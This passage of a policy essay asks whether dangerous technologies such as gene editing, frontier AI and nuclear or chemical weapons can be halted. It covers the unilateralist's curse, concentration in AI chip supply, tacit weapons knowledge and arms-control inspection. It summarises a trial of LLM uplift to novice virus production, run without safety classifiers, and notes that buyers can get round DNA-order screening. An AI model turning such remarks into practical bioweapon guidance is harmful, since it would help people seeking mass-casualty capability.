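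The risk that a government reverses its decision to stop grows with time, just as the risk that at least one does so grows with the number of parties. If a single government has a 1 per cent chance each year of reversing its decision, the chance that it does so within 50 years is about 40 per cent.

The formula holds only if the decisions are independent, and in practice they seldom are, partly because of shared regulation. Suppose 500 laboratories are subject to a rule that has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the rule works, none of them goes ahead, and if it fails, each does so with probability 1 per cent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then about 10 per cent. Each laboratory's overall chance of going ahead is 0.1 per cent, so treating the laboratories as independent would give 39 per cent.

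Deterrence changes p itself. An actor that expects a penalty, or expects a rival to respond in kind, has a reason to hold back.

Imitation usually makes restraint harder, because an actor is more likely to go ahead if it sees, or merely fears, that a rival is doing so. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. When each side suspects the other, p can rise for everyone before anybody has built anything.

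### The unilateralist's curse

Rotblat's story comes from *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, by the philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016). They showed that a group can go ahead with projects too often even if every member cares only about the common good. Each member estimates a project's value, and some estimates are too high. If any member can carry out the project alone, the one who most overrates it decides for everybody. They named this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overvalued the item.

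In their model, each estimate is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so the project does harm, and the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. One person has about a 16 per cent chance of judging the project worthwhile. With four people, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent. The model leaves out expected profit, which gives some firms a further reason to go ahead.

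People seem to behave roughly this way. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. Participants often went ahead when a project looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They were more careful when few people could act and those few knew the stakes were high, because nobody wanted sole responsibility for a disaster. This caution, which the formula does not include, may also make a field with five capable firms safer than one with 500.

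Bostrom and colleagues suggested three remedies. One is for the members of the group to share their information and reasoning before anyone acts. This fails if they still disagree afterwards, or if the information is itself dangerous, as with a recipe for a virus.

Each member can also correct privately for the curse. Someone about to act alone should ask why nobody else has, and require a larger expected benefit. In a version of the model where good and bad projects are equally common, each of two people should act only if they estimate the value at 0.54 or more, and each of four only if they estimate it at 1 or more. Few people could calculate such a threshold for a real decision, but it is easier to make a habit of asking why others have held back.

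The third remedy is to let the group decide, by majority vote or by following existing laws and customs. Members may disagree as long as they comply. This can work well within one country, but if scientists everywhere obey their national laws, the country with the most favourable view of the project decides for the world. A vote between countries might exclude a country that gave up the necessary skills because it thought the project dangerous, and another country might take part and then ignore the result.

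In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the Oxford researcher Armstrong argued that society already does much to counter the curse. He gave the example of a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects, and who should pass it on because later trials exist to catch such problems. He expected the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he placed future AI in all three groups. His reply is therefore much less reassuring about the fields Joy feared than about ordinary research.

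The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes a blunter criticism, crediting people who defied the majority with much of human progress. Bostrom and colleagues had conceded that history might not support a general rule of conformity. The essay also says well-meaning individuals play only a minor part in the spread of weapons technology, because the technology's dangers are widely understood. But in the late 1970s, when only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, the staff of the *Progressive* magazine pieced the mechanism together and published it. They believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

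### When one party can say no

The curse also works in reverse. If every member of a group can block a project, the one who most underrates it decides for everybody, and the group turns down too many good projects. Suppose any one of twenty countries could forbid a line of medical research worldwide. If each independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a useful treatment, the world would have a 64 per cent chance of losing it. Handing out vetoes to make dangerous research harder therefore also means losing some useful research.

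A single party may also be able to block a treaty to stop research. If twenty countries must all ratify it and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of doing so, the treaty has only a 36 per cent chance of taking effect. The negotiators could let it begin with whichever countries are willing, but then More's objection to a partial halt would apply.

### How many can do the work?

Joy described GNR as within reach of individuals and small groups, and genetics fits that description best of the fields considered here. Lewis and colleagues gave the example of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. A single team synthesised the virus's genome and published the work, although other researchers might have refrained. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders, which provides some control, but their customers are laboratories in many countries.

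Human embryo editing has no such obvious point of control. Fertility clinics around the world handle embryos, and the editing tools are ordinary laboratory supplies. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, a step that most of his colleagues opposed. The parties who would have to agree in genetics therefore include individual laboratories and clinics as well as large companies.

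Advanced chips are at the other extreme. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each stage of AI production is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share, multiplied by 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration, so an index of 2,500 corresponds to four firms.

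| Stage | Who leads | Index | Equivalent number of equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machines that print the most advanced chips** | ASML, with the whole market | 10,000 | 1 |
| **Advanced chip packaging** | TSMC, with 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| **High-bandwidth memory** | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, with the whole market | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| **Cloud computing** | Three firms, with 63% | 1,410 | 7 |
| **Frontier models, by developer (2025)** | No dominant firm | about 490 | 20 |
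| **Frontier models, by country (2026, part-year)** | United States and China | 5,539 | 1.8 |

Factories in Taiwan also make 92 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. A government with authority over one of these suppliers can delay developers everywhere without their consent. China has shown that a government can do this with raw materials. It produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. But cutting off supplies affects only future chips, so developers can keep using the ones they have.

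### Is frontier AI more like a weapons programme?

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models of the day, falls between genetics and chip-making in the number of parties that must agree to stop. Fortune (2026) reported that a handful of laboratories in the United States and China dominate the field. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of those laboratories, said he was uncomfortable with this concentration of power, which had come about "almost by accident".

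The main barrier to entry is cost. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-2 cost $50,000, GPT-3 $2.1 million and GPT-4 $41 million. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), single training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips already costs three to five billion dollars and needs as much as 180 megawatts of power.

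Most of the hardware also belongs to a few companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent. The five largest owners are all American, so the United States government has legal authority over most of the machines.

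Chinese developers are much more prominent in counts of models. In Akimitsu's data, they released 79 of the 164 frontier models of 2025, and American developers released 68. This count treats small and huge models alike, so it probably overstates how many developers are at the true frontier. Chip ownership figures, in turn, understate what a company can do with rented chips.

Most of the decisions in frontier AI therefore fall under two governments, about as few parties as in the agreement between Argentina and Brazil. In this respect AI resembles a weapons programme, and More's six billion seems even less relevant. But AI developers are private companies, neither government can assume that the other will stop, and by the formula two eager governments are no safer than many reluctant ones.

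According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's supply of computing power for their AI development and services at the end of 2025. If those five stopped, others could rent or buy machines and continue the work, unless the rule also applied to the machines' owners.

The number of parties that would have to agree depends above all on which models are dangerous. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that developers will train about 14 to 16 models each year through 2028 with at least a tenth of the computing used in the largest training run up to that point. If only the newest and largest models are dangerous, a halt would involve perhaps a dozen developers, and fewer if some of them release several models each.

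The number of parties grows quickly if the danger begins at a fixed level. The European Union's AI Act places special requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. About 30 publicly available models had passed that mark by April 2025, and Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Their forecast extrapolates trends from 2017 to 2023, so the exact figures are doubtful, but falling costs also suggest that the number will grow. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a model that had cost tens of millions of dollars to train could be reproduced three years later, by 2026, for less than ten million, so a determined state "can always build last year's model".

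The United States and China could therefore begin a halt at the frontier with few other parties, but they would have to bring in more countries and companies every year to keep everyone below the same level of capability.

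## Can know-how be given up?

Weapon designers and biologists rely not only on written instructions but also on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and from colleagues. Such skill is hard to write down, just as few people could explain in words how to ride a bicycle. It spreads slowly, and it can disappear if everyone who has it retires without training a successor. Joy's view that ideas can be freely copied leaves out this skill. It implies that a government that gives up a weapon gives up only objects, which anyone with the instructions can make again.

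### Could the world forget how to make a bomb?

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh applied this idea to nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argued that if design stopped and nobody trained new designers for perhaps two generations, the world would in an important sense have uninvented the bomb. A government that wanted nuclear weapons after that would still have diagrams and records but would have to reinvent much of the work.

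Their evidence included interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. MacKenzie described the interviews when he reprinted the article in *Knowing Machines* (1996). By the 1980s the designers had some of the fastest computers in the world and programs of up to a million lines, but they still did not fully trust the results. They considered a prediction of a bomb's explosive power pretty good if it came within 25 per cent of the measured figure. Deciding which parts of a program to believe took judgement, and a new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but could not.

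These people had a motive to stress the importance of their own judgement. Many feared a ban on nuclear tests, and if only they could pass on their skill, that was a good reason to keep them at work. But neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists denied that the skill mattered. A more serious limitation is that nearly all of them had worked on sophisticated modern weapons, which leave little room for error, whereas a cruder bomb may need much less judgement.

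In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the atomic bomb. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. The physics was largely known at the start, and most of the unexpected work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles. Later programmes had similar practical problems even when they had help.

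| Country | Start of programme and first test | Help from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 1942–1945 | None |
| **Soviet Union** | 1945–1949 | A detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs |
| **Britain** | 1947–1952 | More than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| **France** | 1955–1960 | No known copying of an earlier design |
| **China** | About 1955–1964 | Soviet training and a reactor, but little on weapon design |

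The Soviet and British teams both set out to copy the American bomb, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, had to explain why he needed as many as 70 people, and he eventually needed many times that number. In 1944 the British planned for a research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By 1952 they had more than 5,000, including over 1,000 working on the weapon itself.

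MacKenzie and Spinardi cautioned that these dates don't show how long the design alone would have taken, because each country also had to make its own fissile material. The countries also differed in wealth and urgency. Although copying was slow, all five countries in the table succeeded with their first test. South Africa, whose devices were of the simplest type, needed only about 20 people to build them once it had the uranium. The need for tacit knowledge seems to have delayed these programmes without stopping any of them.

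An American experiment in the 1960s also suggests that designing a nuclear weapon is easier than building one. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the Livermore weapons laboratory chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but they did not have to obtain plutonium, or cast or assemble anything.

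### The second inventor's advantages

Anyone rebuilding the bomb would already know that it can be built. The former American official Christopher Ford raised this objection in *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament* (2024), arguing that rebuilding it from scratch would be "vastly easier that second time". MacKenzie and Spinardi had already conceded the point. Before 1945 the Soviet government doubted that a bomb was feasible enough to justify an all-out effort, and Hiroshima removed that doubt. The Americans also revealed that they had made bombs from both uranium and plutonium, so later programmes could safely concentrate on one of them.

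In an earlier paper, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, Ford also warned that a former nuclear power may find it "terribly hard to re-learn" weapon design after a long absence. The two statements are compatible, because rebuilding may be much easier than the original invention and still take longer than a government in a crisis can wait.

The skills also survive outside weapons laboratories. People who work in nuclear power learn to handle and machine fissile material, and specialists in mining and conventional arms learn to shape explosions. South Africa and Sweden kept their nuclear industries when they gave up weapons, so people there continued to use much of the relevant expertise. To let it fade, they would have had to give up useful civilian work as well, a much larger sacrifice than either country made.

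The weapons laboratories have kept their skills without full nuclear tests. In the 1990s some American designers feared that their successors would trust untested computer models too much. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test* describes how the laboratories recruited and trained a new generation using powerful supercomputers and underground plutonium experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. Their managers still said that the reliability of the weapons depended on expert judgement. This supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's view of what designers know, but the training of new designers suggests that accidental forgetting is less likely than they thought.

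To forget a skill deliberately, a government would have to break up the institutions that pass it on. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), Nick Ritchie similarly described lasting disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole weapons complex, including its materials, skills and institutions. None of the governments in the earlier cases went that far.

### Why biological weapons were hard to make

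Genetics needs no rare materials, which is partly why Joy feared it, so skill matters even more there. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared the American and Soviet programmes with smaller ones run by Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She found that money, equipment and written procedures did not guarantee success. Teams did better when experienced people stayed together, shared what they had learned and had managers who let them solve problems. Secrecy often kept scientists at one site from learning how colleagues elsewhere had dealt with the same difficulty. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and some trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin failed.

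Her cases suggest that secrecy hinders a programme, which is encouraging for a ban because anyone who breaks it has to work in secret. But the United States and the Soviet Union did eventually make biological weapons, and most of the work she studied took place before scientists could cheaply order synthetic DNA or use an AI model for advice.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such advice can replace a teacher. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. All could search the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous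 requests.

Together, the tasks imitated making a virus from a known genetic sequence, although the virus was a harmless kind commonly used in gene therapy. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference so small that it could easily be due to chance.

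With only nine successes, the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned beforehand, and estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have made no difference, or may have more than doubled a novice's chances. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and grew cells about six days sooner. They had more trouble assembling DNA, because the AI models often gave them wrong sequences or materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which makes sense if much of the difficulty lay in handling cells and equipment.

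Models helped novices much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Together, the two results suggest that the models of the time conveyed facts and reasoning better than practical skill.

This offers little reassurance. Nine beginners completed the core of the work in eight weeks without a teacher, though the organisers had given them a laboratory and materials that someone working in secret would have to find. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may make fewer errors in the DNA work. A halt that depends on novices remaining unable to do the work would therefore need new trials as the models improve.

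### What the knowledge cannot replace

Someone who has all the necessary knowledge may still lack a material or a machine. For nuclear weapons the obstacle is fissile material. Michael Aaron Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists enriched uranium or plutonium first among the things a country needs for a bomb. Making either one takes large plants that are expensive and hard to hide. The workforce that built the American plutonium reactors at Hanford peaked at 45,000.

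Shortages of both fissile material and skill slowed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Although Iraq began work in the mid-1970s and bought much of its equipment from Western companies, by 1991 it had neither a finished weapon design nor enough fissile material. Israel had bombed the reactor that might have supplied plutonium, and Iraq had too few people skilled in enriching uranium or designing the weapon. If Iraq had been able to buy enriched uranium, only the shortage of weapon design skill would still have slowed it.

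Biology's nearest equivalent to fissile material is synthetic DNA. Someone who wants to make a virus from a genetic sequence on a computer must first turn the sequence into physical DNA. Most laboratories order DNA from companies, which can compare an order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and refuse to fill it. These checks are a much weaker barrier than the need for fissile material. A buyer can look for a company that does not check, or acquire a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory, and someone who already has a natural sample of a germ may not need synthetic DNA. A refusal might delay a determined expert by weeks or months, though it could stop a beginner.

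A developer that knows how to train a frontier AI model still needs many thousands of advanced chips and the power to run them. A government that cuts off the supply of chips can hold back a newcomer for years, because chipmakers' manufacturing skill is hard to copy. But a developer that already has a large cluster can keep training models unless someone also monitors how it uses the chips.

Molecular nanotechnology has no such bottleneck yet, because nobody has built the self-copying machines that Joy feared. In 2000, he thought the breakthrough leading to molecular assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but it has not happened. Until someone finds a workable method, no government can know which material or instrument it would have to control.

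### What can be copied in AI?

Anyone can immediately copy some of the things that AI developers use. A published method is available to every engineer who can read the paper. The weights of a trained model, the numbers that determine how it responds, are a computer file. Once a company releases them, people can download and share them, and the company cannot recall them. Using a downloaded model also takes little of the skill that went into training it. Soviet scientists still needed four years to build a bomb after they had a diagram of one, whereas model weights are already the finished product. In this respect AI fits Joy's description better than nuclear weapons do.

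Other things are much harder to copy. Engineers learn from experience how to keep thousands of chips working together for months and how to tell when a training run is going wrong. Companies collect and clean data they do not publish. A copy of a model also does not include the cluster its developer would use to train the next one. A country or company that has only the released weights can use and adapt today's model but may not be able to improve on it much.

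The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones (those with downloadable weights) gives a rough idea of how long a capability stays exclusive to its inventors. In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, it put the average lag at about three months on an index that combines many tests. Neither estimate covers the models of 2026. Both may understate the lag, since open developers can tune their models to well-known tests and closed developers may have stronger models that they have not released. The lag also depends on companies continuing to give their models away, which they could stop doing or their governments could prevent.

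Chips become a weaker barrier as methods improve. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly the computing needed for a fixed level of performance fell. It halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months.

Even that range may not capture all the uncertainty. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, and skills such as programming may follow a different trend. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the gain came from changes that help mainly at large scale, and that progress for small models had been far slower. If this is right, a group with few chips benefits less from better methods than the average suggests.

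### How long could a halt hold?

Some people think no halt can last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the technology completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. Anders Sandberg discussed the conjecture in *Differential Technology Development*, mentioning Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, which came centuries before the helicopter, and Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator of the 1820s, which engineers had mostly built by 1991.

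Such examples are weak support for the conjecture, because people remember the old ideas that someone later built and forget the others. The conjecture also covers the whole future of civilisation, so a halt of fifty years would not contradict it. Sandberg himself thought that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision. He also argued that the order in which technologies arrive matters. If people had invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, they could have prevented huge epidemics in the Americas. A halt that is bound to end can still save lives if people use the time to develop a defence.

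A halt in nuclear weapons work can last for decades. South Africa's has lasted about 35 years, although the country kept its uranium and much of its expertise. Fading skills would probably delay a restart by some years, which could give other countries time to notice and respond. But the main obstacle to a restart is the control of fissile material, and a state with a stock of it could move much faster.

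A halt in genetics would be more fragile, because permitted research keeps the same skills in daily use. A trained laboratory that had stopped making a certain kind of virus could probably resume within months. The halt would last only as long as every capable laboratory held back, since almost none of the know-how would be forgotten. A halt in molecular nanotechnology would be easy to keep for now, because nobody can do what it would forbid, but nobody has a sound basis for predicting how long that will remain true.

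For AI, the answer depends on access to chips. If the leading companies stopped and open developers carried on with enough computing power, the open models might catch up within months or a couple of years. If governments instead limited everyone else to a hundredth of the computing power that a dangerous model requires, better methods would close that gap in about four and a half years at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, with a range of about three to eight years. Cheaper chips would shorten the time, and a halt that also covered research into more efficient training would lengthen it.

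## Can forbidden work be told apart from permitted work?

Whether a halt lasts depends partly on whether anyone would notice a violation. Joy expected checking to become harder the more closely forbidden work resembled legitimate work. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) developed a similar idea into a theory and tested it on the history of arms control. They argued that checking is also difficult because governments worry about what else inspectors will learn.

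### Detection and disclosure

Distinguishability, in their theory, is how easily an observer can tell the military uses of a technology from the civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people make and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert a civilian version into a weapon. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship because it has heavy guns and armour, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones.

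When forbidden and permitted work look alike, inspectors need more information to detect a violation. Suppose that one laboratory in 1,000 is breaking an agreement, and that a brief visit raises suspicions at 90 per cent of guilty laboratories and 5 per cent of innocent ones (the figures are invented). If inspectors visit all 1,000, they will suspect about 50 innocent laboratories and probably the guilty one. To find out which is guilty, they have to look much more closely at every laboratory they suspect.

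A closer inspection reveals more sensitive information when a technology is highly integrated, meaning that it is widely used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Cheap, versatile technologies tend to be highly integrated. Inspectors who visit a drone factory to check for armed models might also see the power system of a valuable commercial drone, or learn how many military drones the country could build in a war. A rival with this information could copy the power system or plan to bomb the factory.

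Vaynman and Volpe expected governments to face a detection problem when a technology's forbidden uses are hard to tell apart from its permitted ones, and a disclosure problem when the technology is widely used.

| Type of technology | Main obstacle | Examples | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish, few uses** | Neither problem is serious | Long-range missiles since 1970; space technology until 1970 | Limits that each side could check from a distance |
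| **Hard to distinguish, few uses** | Detection | Nuclear technology; chemical weapons; biotechnology before 1953 | Intrusive inspections, or a ban only on use |
| **Easy to distinguish, many uses** | Disclosure | Warships, aircraft, artillery, armoured vehicles | Limits checked by national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish, many uses** | Both | Cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970, biotechnology since 1953 | Almost nothing, apart from a biological weapons treaty without inspections |

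### Evidence from missiles and satellites

The study covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to deliver them. Vaynman and Volpe divided those that changed greatly over time into separate episodes, for a total of 29. Only five episodes, too few to establish a rule, involved a technology that was widely used and whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart. States reached no agreement in four of them. The fifth produced the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated.

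Technologies whose rating changed provide more persuasive evidence. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known launch centres, while the missiles stood in underground silos. The Americans could now tell them apart from a distance and stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. Better spy satellites must have helped, but an American intelligence estimate of 1971 emphasised the differences between the space rockets and the missiles.

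Space weapons became harder to tell apart from peaceful spacecraft. When states agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, satellites had few uses, and American analysts were confident that they could recognise a weapon. A decade later, armed forces and businesses relied on satellites, and a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite for repairs could also have damaged it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. Bad relations do not fully explain the failure, since the two governments signed a missile agreement in June 1979 while the anti-satellite talks were making little progress.

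The theory works less well for civilian industries. Vaynman and Volpe rated chemical technology and modern biotechnology identically, as hard to distinguish, with few military uses and a great many civilian ones. Yet they placed chemicals among the technologies with few uses, where inspection is possible, and biotechnology among those with many. They justified this by showing that the chemical industry came to accept inspectors and the biotechnology industry opposed them. The explanation is sensible, but nobody could have predicted the industries' responses from the ratings alone. Anyone who wants to halt commercial research mainly needs to know whether companies will let inspectors in.

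### The technologies they left out

Vaynman and Volpe counted only complete weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They excluded components, technologies that only improve other weapons, support systems such as railways, and means of production. These exclusions cover much of what Joy wanted to limit, because methods of editing genes or training computer models can be used to make many things, and few of those are weapons.

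They quickly rated some of the excluded technologies, judging semiconductors, high-performance computers and additive manufacturing (3D printing) to be hard to distinguish and widely used. They also noted that states had never seriously considered limiting any excluded technology by international agreement. They thought it would be misleading to make the theory look more successful by adding these cases, because governments had little reason to want limits on technologies that benefited them all. We therefore cannot tell from their data what would happen if governments came to fear a general-purpose technology and wanted to restrain it.

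The study mentions one attempt to police the means of producing weapons. After the First World War, the victors forbade Germany to make most weapons, and their inspectors tried to separate general machinery from arms machinery in a country with 7,000 factories. Many machines could serve either purpose, so the inspectors had to keep making surprise visits, which Germany accepted because it had lost the war.

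Both problems should be smaller when a government checks companies in its own country, because it already has legal power to enter their premises and is not a military rival. Companies would still fear that inspectors might leak secrets to competitors, but courts can punish such leaks. The theory is therefore most discouraging about agreements between rival countries, which any worldwide halt would need.

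Vaynman and Volpe were very pessimistic about AI. They expected military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. An inspector would need access to the inner workings, and governments would refuse because the same software might support many other weapons and products. They suggested that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities, much as the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession. They acknowledged that others could then respond only after the damage was done. Such limits would be little help against the self-copying technologies that worried Joy most, because the damage might keep spreading.

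### Inspecting the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a weapons ban can work inside a large commercial industry. It took effect in 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out its inspections.

The treaty defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), any chemical intended for use as a weapon counts as one, whether or not it is on the treaty's lists. For example, the treaty allows research into painkillers using epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog, but forbids using it as a poison. Chemists have made epibatidine in laboratories since the 1990s, but they gave up trying to develop painkillers from it because safe doses were too hard to control. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition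 leader Alexei Navalny with it. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) recounts the Director-General's reply that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon, wherever it comes from.

Inspectors cannot see what a chemical is intended for, so they also work from three lists of chemicals, which the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes. Schedule 1 has the tightest controls and includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some legitimate uses, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry often makes in large quantities. Phosgene is on Schedule 3 because it was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

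Governments must declare the relevant chemicals and plants every year, a duty restated in the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). They must also declare many plants that make no listed chemicals, if the site produced more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in the previous year, or more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. The OPCW has usually planned 241 industry inspections a year. The British authority alone contacts about 350 organisations annually for this information.

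Negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention began in 1980. Western governments insisted on inspections, and once the Soviet Union agreed to them in 1987, the talks turned to civilian plants. Governments wanted to protect unrelated military sites, and companies wanted to protect trade secrets. The negotiators settled on managed access, which lets inspectors enter a site but allows their hosts to lock away documents or cover sensitive equipment. Chemical companies helped write the procedures. Many already dealt with government inspectors at home, and by the 1990s the industry was so mature that a visitor would learn little of much value to a competitor.

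Biotechnology companies had far more to keep secret, because their value often lay in unpublished discoveries. They campaigned against adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, and talks on doing so failed in the early 2000s.

The chemical treaty has an excellent record on declared weapons. Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and NACWC, India's authority for the treaty, reports that the last of it was destroyed in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. By the end of August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 3,518 chemical weapons inspections, not counting routine visits to industry, according to an account published by UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

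Undeclared weapons are a much harder problem. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared 26 sites. A senior UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell, the head of the OPCW (2025) said he had no doubt that that government had continuously tried to mislead inspectors. In January 2026 inspectors went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders but learned that someone had removed them a month earlier. In May they found a large undeclared stock of chemical weapons with the new government's help, *Asharq Al-Awsat* reported, and in August they confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs.

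In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in England in 2018, poisoning Navalny twice and using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. Russia denies using chemical weapons. The OPCW has confirmed that battlefield samples from Ukraine contained a riot control agent, which the treaty forbids in warfare, but Syria is the only country where its members have given it a standing mandate to identify who used chemical weapons.

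All these accusations concern governments and their armed forces, not ordinary chemical companies. This may be because routine inspections deter companies, or because few companies ever wanted to make nerve gas. Companies gave up very little under the treaty, since the most tightly controlled chemicals had hardly any customers. The treaty is therefore good evidence that an industry will accept inspectors when it loses little business by complying, but weaker evidence that companies would accept inspectors enforcing a ban on something they hoped to sell.

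### Why nuclear safeguards are easier to accept

Civilian and military nuclear work are also hard to tell apart, yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows enrichment as long as the material is under safeguards. Vaynman and Volpe think governments tolerate intrusive inspections because inspecting nuclear plants reveals little about the rest of an economy or army. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspections to steal industrial secrets, but only about nuclear technology. They also saw an advantage in letting the Soviets confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb. Argentina and Brazil later let each other's specialists into their plants.

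Nuclear inspectors can also rely on physical measurements. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could identify it by the neutrons its warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent test for whether a system is likely to cause harm. Methods for studying what happens inside neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

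### Where genetics, nanotechnology and AI belong

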